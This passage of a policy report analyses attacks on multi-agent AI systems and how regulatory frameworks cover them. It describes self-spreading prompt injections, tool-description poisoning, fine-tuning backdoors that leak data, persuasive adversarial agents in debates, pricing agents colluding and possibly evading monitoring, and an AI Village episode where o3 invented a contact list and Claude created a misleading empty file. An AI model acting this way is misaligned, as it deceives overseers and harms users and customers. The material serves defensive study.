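A prompt injection becomes much more dangerous if it can copy itself. The hostile text contains instructions to do something harmful and to copy the text into messages to other agents. Each agent that follows these instructions exposes the agents it messages, much as a computer worm spreads between machines.

Whether the text spreads widely depends on the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects. If each one contacts four others and half of them obey, that number is 2, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 compromised agents. If a filter reduces the share that obey to one in five, the number falls to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of five agents, including the original one. An imperfect filter can therefore be worth having, although this simple model assumes that every contact is new and that all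 agents are equally vulnerable.

Attackers are already trying to plant such text. According to Reid and colleagues, a risk assessment of Moltbook found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. One actor had posted 60 duplicates addressed to "AI agents reading this". The count of attempts doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Because of the flaw that let outsiders edit existing posts, an attacker could also make a post hostile after somebody had checked it.

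Shared tools allow hostile instructions to reach agents that never communicate with each other. *MCPTox* (2025) describes tool poisoning, in which an attacker registers a tool whose description looks ordinary but contains malicious instructions. The agent reads the description while planning and treats the malicious command as a required step in using the tool, so the attack can succeed before the agent has used the tool.

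The Model Context Protocol makes this possible because the software puts the names and descriptions of available tools into the model's standing instructions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) lists four parts of a tool that can carry an attack: its name, description, parameters and responses. A filter that examines only responses would miss attacks in the other three.

Tests also have to distinguish between these routes. *MCPTox* moved attacks designed for tool responses into tool descriptions, and their success rate dropped sharply. An agent that resists these adapted attacks may still be vulnerable to instructions written specifically for tool descriptions.

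Attackers can also poison components further up the supply chain. Reid and colleagues cite research in which text hidden in "skills", packages of instructions that users add to their agents, regularly got past the safeguards of four major agent frameworks. In another experiment, researchers poisoned a small fraction of the examples used to fine-tune a model. This planted a hidden behaviour that, when triggered, made the resulting agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Any organisation that builds on such a model inherits the vulnerability, however carefully it vets its own agents.

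False information can spread in the same way without any hostile instruction. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies, were organising an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list, and the other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. The agents searched for four days and spent more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

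A filter for malicious instructions would not have helped, because there were none. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. These records could have shown that the file came from an agent in the search and had no outside source. After an attack, they would also help investigators find everything that came from a poisoned message.

### When agents vote on an action

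The six agencies recommend agreement among several agents for both moderate-stakes and high-stakes actions. They do not specify how many agents should vote, how large a majority to require, or whether the agents should run on different models. These details largely determine how much protection the vote gives.

Suppose five agents review an unsafe payment, and each wrongly approves it 10% of the time, independently of the others. The payment goes through if at least three approve. The probability of that is:

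10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five reviewers err. A majority vote therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. But the benefit shrinks quickly if an attacker controls some of the reviewers.

| Reviewers the attacker controls | Unsafe payments approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 5.2% |
| Two | 27.1% |
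| Three or more | 100% |

The attacker has two votes and needs only one of the three honest reviewers to err, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A single honest reviewer errs 10% of the time, so the group is almost three times as likely to approve the payment. Adding reviewers without protecting them could therefore make an organisation less safe.

A stricter voting rule helps against compromised reviewers but makes the system less useful. If all five reviewers must approve a payment, an attacker who controls two votes succeeds only when the other three reviewers all err, which happens 0.1% of the time. But one hostile reviewer can then block every payment. Even without an attacker, the group would block 41% of harmless payments if each reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of them. Referring split votes to a person would avoid some of these delays but create more approval requests.

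#### Why five copies are not five opinions

The 0.9% figure holds only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers built on the same model share its training and therefore many of its blind spots. If they also receive the same instructions and documents, a case that fools one will often fool the others. If all five always err together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

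Partial overlap in the reviewers' weaknesses also makes a majority vote less reliable. If all five reviewers approve the same 5% of unsafe payments because of a shared weakness, and each independently approves about 5.3% of the rest, each reviewer still has an overall error rate of 10%. But the majority now approves about 5.1% of unsafe payments, six times as many as with independent reviewers.

An attacker can exploit the reviewers' shared model without compromising any reviewer, because one document that fools the model may get all five votes.

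Using different models reduces this problem but may not remove it. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure doesn't apply directly to the payment example, where a yes-or-no vote has only one wrong answer, but it suggests that models from different suppliers share many misconceptions.

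#### When no trusted party counts the votes

The arithmetic depends on reliable software collecting the votes. If agents must instead agree by messaging each other, a dishonest agent can give different answers to different others.

The Byzantine generals problem is how to reach agreement when some participants are faulty and may send false messages. Leslie Lamport and colleagues showed in 1982 that agreement requires that fewer than a third of the participants be faulty, unless signed messages prevent participants from misreporting what others said.

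A group of three agents therefore cannot tolerate even one compromised member. If A receives "approve" from B, but C reports that B told it "reject", A cannot determine whether B or C is compromised. It takes at least four agents to tolerate one compromised member, and at least seven to tolerate two. Under these conditions, the insurer's five reviewers could tolerate only one.

If the condition is met, the honest agents can reach the same decision, but that decision may still be wrong. Schroeder de Witt points out that the trade-offs between security and performance are unknown for autonomous agents that communicate in ordinary language.

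### How one persuasive agent changes a group's answer

So far each reviewer has voted alone. If reviewers discuss a case first, a dishonest one can also change the honest ones' minds.

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack on groups of three agents. The agents answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, read each other's answers and revised their own. The group's final answer was the majority answer after three rounds. In the attacked groups, one agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer and persuade the others.

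The adversary generally reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 percentage points. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points in GPT-3.5 groups. But in GPT-4o groups it changed by −6 to +9 points, and agreement with the adversary declined. Adding agents or rounds gave little protection.

Two later studies found that the problem persists. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) also examined a single persuasive adversary in a debate and, according to Reid and colleagues, measured a similar loss of 10 to 40 points.

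*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and five rounds of debate. Among the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at first, it counted how often at least one of those agents was wrong by the end.

| Honest agents' model and test | No attacker | Attacker on the same model | Same attacker, with one honest agent replaced by a different model |
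|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

An attacker's effect ranged from large to almost none, but an honest agent on a different model (gpt-oss-120b) helped in all three cases. It may have helped partly because it was better at the questions, especially compared with Llama, so diversity alone may not explain the improvement.

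A different model can also be the attacker. In groups of Llama agents without a prior attacker, replacing one with an honest gpt-oss-120b raised the honest agents' final accuracy from 42% to 71%, but replacing it with a hostile one reduced accuracy to 22%. On these figures, swapping in an outside model improves expected accuracy only if the probability that it is hostile is below about 59%, the break-even point between a 29-point gain and a 20-point loss. Few organisations would accept anything near that risk, so whether the new model can be trusted matters at least as much as how much it differs from the others.

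None of these debate experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. GPT-4o's resistance in 2024 suggests that better models may be harder to sway, though GPT-4.1 still lost more correct answers on the science test when an attacker took part.

Discussion between agents can make their answers worse even when every agent is honest. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that debate sometimes reduced accuracy over time, including in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents often switched from correct to incorrect answers because they favoured agreement. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were harder to persuade, but became much more persuasive when others could read their reasoning. Requiring reviewers to share detailed reasoning could therefore give a compromised reviewer more influence.

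The simplest protection is to collect every reviewer's vote before any of them sees the others' answers. Reid and colleagues also suggest varying the order in which agents contribute, shortening the conversation history and assigning one agent to disagree. A blind vote prevents reviewers from correcting each other's mistakes, so an organisation could allow discussion afterwards and refer the case to a person if the outcome changes.

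### Collusion between pricing agents

In the attacks described so far, at least one principal is harmed by its own agent or by another agent in the group. Collusion can instead benefit all the principals involved and harm outsiders. If two hotels' pricing agents keep room rates high, both hotels earn more because their guests pay more.

Collusion can be deliberate, as when the hotels tell their agents to coordinate or the agents openly discuss a common price. Agents can also coordinate through hidden signals, which are harder to monitor, and they may not need to communicate at all. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for prices above the competitive level that arise without any human design to collude. Whether this is illegal depends on competition law.

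#### Why high prices can last without an agreement

In a hypothetical example, each hotel earns $10 a day if both charge the high price and $6 if both charge the competitive one. A hotel that undercuts its rival earns $15 on the first day, but the rival then lowers its price permanently and both earn $6 from the next day on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a hotel values future profit. Let *δ* be the value today of one dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the high price is better if:

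10 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 15 + 6*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. A hotel that values tomorrow's dollar at 90 cents should therefore keep its price high, even though it has made no promise to its rival. Economists have long known that patient competitors can behave this way. The newer question is whether language models do so when their principals ask only for profit.

#### Experiments with pricing agents

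Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers ran each version of the instructions 21 times, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. In one version they noted that lower prices usually bring more sales, and in the other they repeated that profit was important. Although the wording differed only slightly, the second version led to clearly higher prices for customers and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

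The agents' notes included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agents then set higher prices. They report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

Real markets have more varied sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They made agents "patient" or "short-sighted" by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

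| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one older learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller didn't weaken collusion either, although prices were close to competitive with five sellers. Keppo and colleagues report that their main findings extended to GPT-5-mini, which also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions are an easy safeguard to add, but a seller that profits from high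 prices has little reason to include them.

How a company connects a model to the market also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods. In this market, buyers choose the cheapest seller, and most standard pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Agents that saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. When agents saw only summaries and updated their pricing strategy periodically, their prices moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other.

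Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of high prices. The auditor would also need to know what data the agent receives and how often it acts.

All of this evidence comes from simulated markets. The closest real-world comparison that Reid and colleagues give is German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms not based on language models. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose by roughly 36%. This makes the risk plausible, but it doesn't show that language models are raising prices in actual markets.

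Agents may also coordinate on something other than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several goods divided the market between them. A marketplace that checks only for matching price rises could miss sellers that have stopped competing for each other's customers.

### Defences for a whole system

#### Isolation

The insurer could follow the six agencies' advice on separating high-risk agents by having an agent with no other tools read claim forms and pass on only a claim number, an amount and a date. Hidden instructions would not fit in those fields, but the amount could still be false, so the payment agent still has to check the figures.

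Isolation is probably the most dependable defence against hostile instructions that spread between agents, because it works even when a model follows them. However, isolated agents have less information to coordinate with. Companies also have to isolate shared files and memory, which spread the false contact list in the AI Village. Isolation does little against collusion through public prices.

#### Signed tools

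A publisher's signature on a tool protects against tampering and against "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one. It doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or an attacker has stolen the signing key, and it doesn't cover the data the tool later returns from a remote server.

Signatures therefore work best with an approved list of tools and versions, which the six agencies recommend verifying regularly. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The volume of new tools makes this vetting difficult. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

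#### Different models

Using several models makes most sense for reviewers, because their value depends on making different mistakes. The debate experiments support this, but different models can still make the same mistake. In the AI Village, agents from several companies treated the same imaginary list as real. Organisations also need to check which model each product runs on, because two products with different names may use the same one.

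No single seller can diversify the pricing agents used across a market. A marketplace could avoid recommending the same agent to every seller, but results from Keppo and colleagues suggest that mixing large and small models would not be enough.

#### Monitoring who influences whom

Logs of individual agents may look normal while an attack spreads between them. An operator can also map which agents' outputs become inputs to others, which Reid and colleagues call interaction-graph analysis. They consider it a possible way to detect dangerous concentrations of influence. For example, if 40 of 50 agents change their answers after reading messages from the same agent, the operator has a reason to investigate.

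The map is less useful if an attacker spreads the influence across many false identities. It also cannot establish intent. Forty agents might change their answers because the message was correct, and sellers might raise prices together because their costs have risen. A marketplace operator can collect the data needed for the map, but on the open internet nobody can see all the interactions, and Reid and colleagues note that the infrastructure to monitor them does not exist.

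#### Halts across platforms

When monitoring reveals an attack, a single platform can suspend an agent, withdraw a tool or pause all transactions, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. These measures also limit unplanned failures, such as thousands of buying agents switching suppliers at once.

An attack is much harder to stop when it spans several platforms. If a poisoned translation tool is available on three marketplaces and only one withdraws it, agents on the other two can keep passing its instructions back to agents on the first. Agents may also have stored the instructions in memory, so restarting the agents without deleting those instructions could restart the attack.

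Reid and colleagues point out that the parts of a solution exist, including trading halts, registry rollbacks and teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. No standards body has brought platform operators together to combine them, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted business. A shared halt would also need safeguards, since an attacker who triggered it falsely could stop honest trade everywhere. Until operators agree on such a system, an organisation can stop its own agents and cut their connections, but it has to ask others to do the same.

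## Which attacks each framework covers

Both IMDA and the six cyber security agencies recommend specific controls against impersonation and prompt injection. Neither mentions falsified reputations, although the agencies advise organisations to use reputation scores. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires protection against manipulated inputs, but only for high-risk systems. In its request for information, NIST asks about agent security but sets no requirements.

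### A scale for coverage

Officials can describe an attack without telling anyone to address it, and a broad duty can cover an attack its drafters never considered. The scale below separates these cases, using false reputations as an example.

| Level | Content of the text | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Nothing that would lead anyone to act against the attack | None |
| General duty | A broad duty or recommendation that reaches the attack without mentioning it | "Check important facts against several sources" |
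| Named | A description of the attack, with no measure aimed at it | "Sellers may inflate their ratings" |
| Control | A measure aimed at the attack | "Count endorsements from the same owner once" |
| Assigned | A legal duty on a particular party to take such measures, test them and answer for failures | "Reputation services must test their scores against fake endorsers every year or pay a fine" |

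A text gets the rating "general duty" only if following it would lead someone to take a step that could stop the attack. Voluntary guidance can't reach the last level, because nobody has to follow it. The scale doesn't measure how well a control works, so human approval would count as a control even though people approved many unsafe actions in experiments.

The table gives each attack's rating and the passage that supports it. Numbers refer to sections, articles or questions, and words in quotation marks are headings in the agencies' guidance.

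| Attack | IMDA, version 1.5 | Six agencies | EU AI Act, Article 15 | NIST's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Control: 2.1.2 | Control: "Identity management" | General duty: 15(5) | Not mentioned |
| Prompt injection | Control: 2.3.1 | Control: "Input management" | Assigned, for high-risk systems: 15(5) | Named: background |
| False reputation | General duty: 2.1.1 | General duty: "Validate outputs" | General duty: 15(4) | Not mentioned |
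| Identity reset | Not mentioned | General duty: "Identity management" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Spread between agents | Control, with a test: 2.3.1 and 2.3.2 | Control: "Isolation" | General duty: 15(4) | Not mentioned |
| Manipulated group decision | General duty: 2.3.2 | Named: "Rogue agents" | General duty: 15(4) | Not mentioned |
| Collusion | Named: 1.2.3 | Named in part: "Rogue agents" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

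Some of these ratings are close calls, especially those between "general duty" and "not mentioned".

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework comes closest to the top level on attacks that spread between agents. It includes a control, a test and a responsible party, but has no legal force. It recommends that agents exchange structured messages, such as function calls with fixed input types, instead of free text, so that fewer unintended instructions pass between them. It also suggests limiting shared memory and testing how other agents behave after an attacker compromises one. The organisation that deploys the agents remains accountable for their actions.

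Two companies in IMDA's case studies go further than the general advice. The pharmaceutical company MSD uses many software products with built-in agents. By default, it restricts each agent to its vendor's own product, which limits how far a problem can spread. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, has employees check outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them, partly to filter out prompt attacks. It expects to stop doing this as the agent becomes more reliable.

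IMDA describes pricing agents from different organisations that watch each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude. It classes this as a collaborative failure, along with poor coordination and conflict, but offers no measure aimed at collusion. Most of its controls protect an organisation from its own agents or from attackers. A seller could follow all of them while its agent charged a collusive price, which would benefit the seller.

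False reputations are classed as "general duty" because of taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a workflow. A careful organisation using it would mark a rating from an outside service as untrusted and consider what its agent might do with it. IMDA also lists biased vendor selection in procurement among the possible harms from agents, but it gives this as an example of unfair treatment and doesn't discuss vendors who cheat.

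IMDA's advice on identity concerns the agents an organisation deploys itself. It would help a company track its own purchasing agents but not recognise a dishonest seller that had returned under a new name.

### The six agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat impersonation as a separate risk. They warn that detection tools may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity, because developers usually tune those tools to recognise normal behaviour. They recommend unique keys, a registry, and regular audits for signs of impersonation.

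Their warning about "squatting" covers malicious agents as well as tools. It is the closest they come to discussing false reputations, since a squatter exploits a good name someone else earned. An approved list helps against squatting, but not against a supplier that builds a false record under its own name.

The agencies recommend lowering an agent's trust score after unusual behaviour, which assumes that the score was accurate to begin with. Their only relevant safeguard is general advice to check critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. This works if the sources are independent, but one attacker can make 78 fake endorsers look like separate sources.

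The agencies' guidance gets a slightly higher rating than IMDA's framework on identity resets because the agencies advise refusing any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry. A seller that returned with a new key would have to register again, which would give the registry's operator a chance to find out who owned it. But the agencies don't tell the operator to check whether the seller had earlier identities.

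They warn that one compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms" in group decisions, but they don't explain how to protect the votes they recommend as a safeguard. Human approval could limit the damage but isn't aimed at the manipulation.

Their warnings about collusion cover "coordination exploits" and hidden channels between agents, which are attacks that begin with a compromised agent. They don't cover two pricing agents that serve their owners' interests by keeping prices high, because neither agent is compromised. The rating is therefore only "named in part".

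The agencies acknowledge that existing threat lists may miss attacks unique to agents. They also say that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. This is a problem for any future rule at the "assigned" level, because a duty to test for an attack has little effect without a reliable test.

### Article 15 and its unfinished standard

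Of the four texts, only Article 15 reaches "assigned", and only for one attack. Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect and respond to several types of attack, including inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

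Prompt injection is not on that list by name, but it fits the description fairly well. The rule is meant to stop outsiders from changing what a system does, so it would be strange to read it as excluding prompt injection. A provider could still argue that a model that follows a hidden instruction has made no mistake, because it is designed to follow instructions. Article 9 requires testing before the system goes on sale. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

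The duty doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, and even then it won't cover most purchasing, coding and customer service agents.

Article 15(4) is broader and vaguer, requiring a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or in its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. A false rating is an error in the agent's environment, and a compromised reviewer in a group of agents is a fault in the system or its environment. The provider therefore has some duty to prepare for both, but the article doesn't specify how much preparation is enough.

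Neither paragraph of Article 15 covers collusion, because a colluding agent is working properly and nobody is attacking it. The article also doesn't cover identity resets, in which a seller takes a new identity so that the buyer's agent never receives its bad record. The seller withholds information but doesn't tamper with the buyer's system.

prEN 18282, the draft European standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, covers threats that arise when agents use tools. Nannini and colleagues report that it treats open-ended code execution as a risk and addresses where in a system to enforce limits on an agent's privileges. In early 2026 it was still a working draft, and its detailed text was confidential. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

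Limiting an agent's privileges would reduce the damage from a prompt injection. It would protect much less against false reputations, because an agent that buys from a dishonest supplier uses only the powers its owner gave it.

### NIST's request and the work that followed

In its January request, NIST named indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, hidden backdoors and models that pursue the wrong objectives. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as authentication flaws, to focus on new risks from the models inside agents.

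In question 1(e), NIST asks which threats are unique to multi-agent systems, and in question 4(c), it asks how organisations manage the risks of dealing with counterparties, including other agents. A respondent could have described reputation fraud in answer to either. But an open question creates no duty, so attacks that fall only under these questions are rated "not mentioned". Neither question is among the nine that NIST prioritised for respondents with limited time.

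Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute review, that respondents filed more than 80 substantive comments. Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that agents pose new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security practices need to be adapted. Commenters saw roles for government that included guiding implementation, helping to share information and promoting standards.

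Later work has made the most concrete progress on impersonation. The guidelines on protecting tokens that NIST finalised in September would count as a control, because someone who steals an agent's token can pose as that agent. Through its standards initiative, NIST also researches authentication and identity for interactions between agents. The October practices on control incidents don't raise the rating for prompt injection, because they treat an action as instructed even when the instruction came from an attacker.

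None of this work gives a company much help with judging a stranger's agent.

### Analysis that goes further than the frameworks

Researchers and international bodies have described attacks between agents more fully than the official frameworks do. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, named self-replicating "agent worms" and secret collusion that distorts markets, and described the available defences as basic. It concluded that future frameworks would need standards for isolation, authenticated communication and incident response. IMDA and the six agencies have since recommended measures for isolation and authenticated communication, but mostly for agents within one organisation.

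Reid and colleagues discuss controls for all seven attacks in the table. They describe reputation fraud directly, with a worked example in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. They explicitly make no policy recommendations, and nobody has a duty to apply their controls. If their report were official guidance, it would rate "control" on false reputations and identity resets, where the four texts rate "general duty" at most. Many of the controls against reputation fraud depend on public infrastructure that nobody has built yet.

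They also discuss two problems that a framework covering only fake identities and endorsements would miss. In "last-mile betrayal", an agent earns trust honestly and then cheats when the stakes are highest. The reports on its record are all genuine, so checking who wrote them would not expose the risk. In "reputation capture", a highly rated agent attracts more customers and therefore more reports, which strengthen its position regardless of the quality of its work.

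Reid and colleagues explain why voluntary controls are unlikely to be enough to prevent collusion. A seller could examine its agent's reasoning for signs of coordination, or test whether the agent behaves differently when told that nobody is monitoring it, but a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to do either. They therefore suggest that a marketplace's rules should require every member to run these checks, and that the operator should look for coordinated price changes itself. They also warn against training that teaches agents, even unintentionally, to evade this monitoring, because the agents may then coordinate in ways that are harder to detect.

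### The technical lists behind the frameworks

Officials often refer organisations to outside lists of threats. The best known for agents is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. Its ten headings include agent goal hijacking, abuse of identity and privileges, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The headings match fairly well the attacks for which IMDA and the six agencies recommend controls. None refers to reputation or collusion in markets.

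IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate include the OWASP list among their further resources, and the six agencies recommend OWASP's work as a basis for threat modelling. The European draft standard did not yet reflect that work in early 2026, because OWASP's findings arrived too late for the drafting cycle, according to Nannini and colleagues.

Frameworks that rely on the same list can share its gaps. OWASP focuses mainly on application security, and a developer who defends against every threat on the list may still build an agent that trusts fake endorsements. The marketplaces and consumer regulators that usually handle such fraud don't write these lists.

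IMDA refers readers to the addendum on securing agentic AI from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency for a fuller list of controls and for instructions on threat modelling and taint tracing. IMDA still described the addendum as a draft in June 2026.

Methods such as taint tracing can uncover threats that nobody has put on a list. If an organisation maps all the outside information that can influence its purchasing agent, the map will include the reputation score, and somebody can then ask who could falsify it. But this depends on who does the exercise. Network engineers may trace the score to a properly authenticated server, conclude that the connection is secure and never ask who wrote the reviews.

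### Do general laws already suffice?

General laws can fill some of these gaps without special rules for agents. Fraud committed through an agent is still fraud, and a general law can apply to a new attack without an amendment. The UK's regulators largely rely on such laws. But each law covers only a particular kind of harm and binds only particular parties.

| Law | Conduct it reaches | Main parties bound | Important gap |
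|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Attacks on high-risk systems | Providers | Ordinary agents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Insecure software and connected devices | Manufacturers | False information that arrives through normal channels |
| EU and UK consumer law | Fake consumer reviews | Traders, including some that publish reviews | Sales between businesses |
| US rule on fake reviews | Fake reviews, including buying and selling them | Businesses | Services that merely host reviews |
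| EU rules on misleading advertising | Deceptive promotion, including to businesses | Advertisers | Services that only publish ratings |
| Competition law | Agreements and coordination between companies | The companies that own the agents | High prices without any agreement |

#### Security duties

Nannini and colleagues include the Cyber Resilience Act among the EU laws that can apply to an agent alongside the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to design products securely and to deal with vulnerabilities after sale. This could help against stolen credentials or a weakness that lets attackers take over an agent. But a reputation attack may not involve any vulnerability in the buyer's software, because the agent can receive a false rating through the proper channel.

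#### Fake reviews

EU law bans traders from submitting false consumer reviews or paying others to do so. A trader that claims its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. Since April 2025, UK law has gone further by requiring traders that publish consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent fake ones. Of the laws compared here, the UK rule comes closest to making a reputation service responsible for its scores.

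The US Federal Trade Commission's rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including reviews by people who don't exist. It covers AI-written reviews, but a service doesn't breach this ban merely by hosting fake reviews.

These laws protect consumers, so they fit agents that shop for people much better than agents that buy for companies. It is also unclear whether every rating counts as a review. If a seller's agent posts a rating of 95 out of 100 for another agent on a blockchain, with no text and no sign of a purchase, a court might have to decide whether the rating is a consumer's evaluation.

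For sales between businesses, the EU's rules on misleading advertising may cover fake endorsements, because they define advertising to include representations "in any form" that promote a trader's goods or services. But these rules mainly concern the advertiser, and they don't require a reputation service to check whether 78 endorsers have the same owner.

#### Competition law

EU and US law prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, and using an agent to make the agreement is no defence. If two hotels' agents exchanged messages about a common room rate, the hotels could face heavy fines.

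The law is less helpful when agents reach the same result without an agreement. A company is generally allowed to observe its rivals' prices and adapt to them independently. If sellers' agents behaved like those in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, a competition authority would struggle to prove that the sellers had agreed to anything. The same is true of the pricing agents in IMDA's example.

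False identities create another gap. Reid and colleagues point out that one party could pose as several independent sellers to coordinate a strategy and evade a marketplace's checks. If one company posed as five sellers, buyers would see five competitors with similar prices, but the ban on price-fixing would not apply because it requires at least two independent companies. Authorities could still act if the company dominated the market or deceived its customers, but they would first have to discover that the five sellers had the same owner.

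General law therefore covers most deliberate fraud, at least in principle. It does less to prevent fraud because, apart from the UK's rule on reviews, it rarely requires anyone to detect false reputations before they cause harm. It also depends on finding the person behind an agent. Reid and colleagues add that the application of many general legal principles to agents' conduct has yet to be worked out, and they leave that task to legal scholars and regulators.

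### A purchasing agent and a manufactured reputation

Suppose a furniture maker in Germany tells its AI purchasing agent to find a supplier of hinges and spend up to €15,000. The agent searches the open internet and checks a public reputation service. It chooses a supplier with eight good reports, no complaints and a Beta score of 0.90, and pays €12,000 in advance, but the hinges never arrive.

The supplier's owner controlled all eight reviewers. Under an earlier name, the same owner had two good reports and eight complaints, for a score of 0.25. If the service had linked these accounts and counted the eight endorsements as one, the supplier's score would have been about 0.31.

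| Source of requirements | Furniture maker | Supplier | Reputation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA (voluntary) | Get human approval for payments; consider untrusted data in its risk assessment | Remain accountable for its own agents | Nothing directly, though the buyer should ask outside providers for transparency |
| Six agencies (voluntary) | Use agents only for low-risk tasks; refuse unregistered agents; get human approval for high-impact actions | Nothing about honest endorsements | Nothing about honest scores |
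| Article 15 | Nothing, since the agent is not high-risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| NIST's request | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| General law | No specific duty to check the reviews | Don't commit fraud or advertise deceptively | Mainly whatever its contracts require |

#### What the buyer could have done

If the furniture maker had followed the six agencies' advice, it probably wouldn't have let an agent spend €12,000 with a stranger. That restriction would have prevented the loss, but it would also have kept the agent from doing most of a purchasing agent's job.

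Under IMDA's framework, a person would have approved the payment. That person would probably have seen a supplier, a reasonable price and a score of 0.90, and had no obvious reason to refuse. IMDA suggests adding useful details to an approval request, such as a confidence score. If the agent based its confidence on the false reputation, the confidence score would have made the request more convincing. The request would have been more useful if it had shown that the supplier had only eight reports, all from new reviewers who had rated nobody else.

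Reid and colleagues give the most practical advice. They suggest that an organisation decide in advance which unknown parties its agents may deal with, how much the agents may risk and what checks must come first. A €1,000 limit on first orders would have capped the furniture maker's loss at that amount. The company could also have refused to pay before delivery. Neither measure requires the buyer to detect the fraud, which is an advantage because the evidence was in the reputation service's records.

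A limit on first orders would not stop a supplier from delivering the first €1,000 of hinges and disappearing after a larger second order. To prevent this, the buyer would need to raise the limit gradually and keep the amount at risk below what the supplier would lose by cheating.

#### What the law asked of the supplier

None of the agent frameworks barred the supplier from inventing endorsements, but this gap matters less because taking €12,000 for goods it never intended to deliver is fraud under ordinary law. The fake endorsements might also breach the rules on misleading advertising. The furniture maker could demand its money back, but it would first have to find the supplier's owner.

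A ban on fraud may be difficult to enforce against a supplier known only by an account name and a cryptographic key. Requiring the supplier to link its agent to a verified company would help the buyer more than another ban on fraud. EU law already requires online marketplaces to collect and check traders' details in some cases, but that duty applies to marketplaces where consumers buy, so it wouldn't cover a reputation service used by a business such as a furniture maker.

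#### Why the reputation service had so few duties

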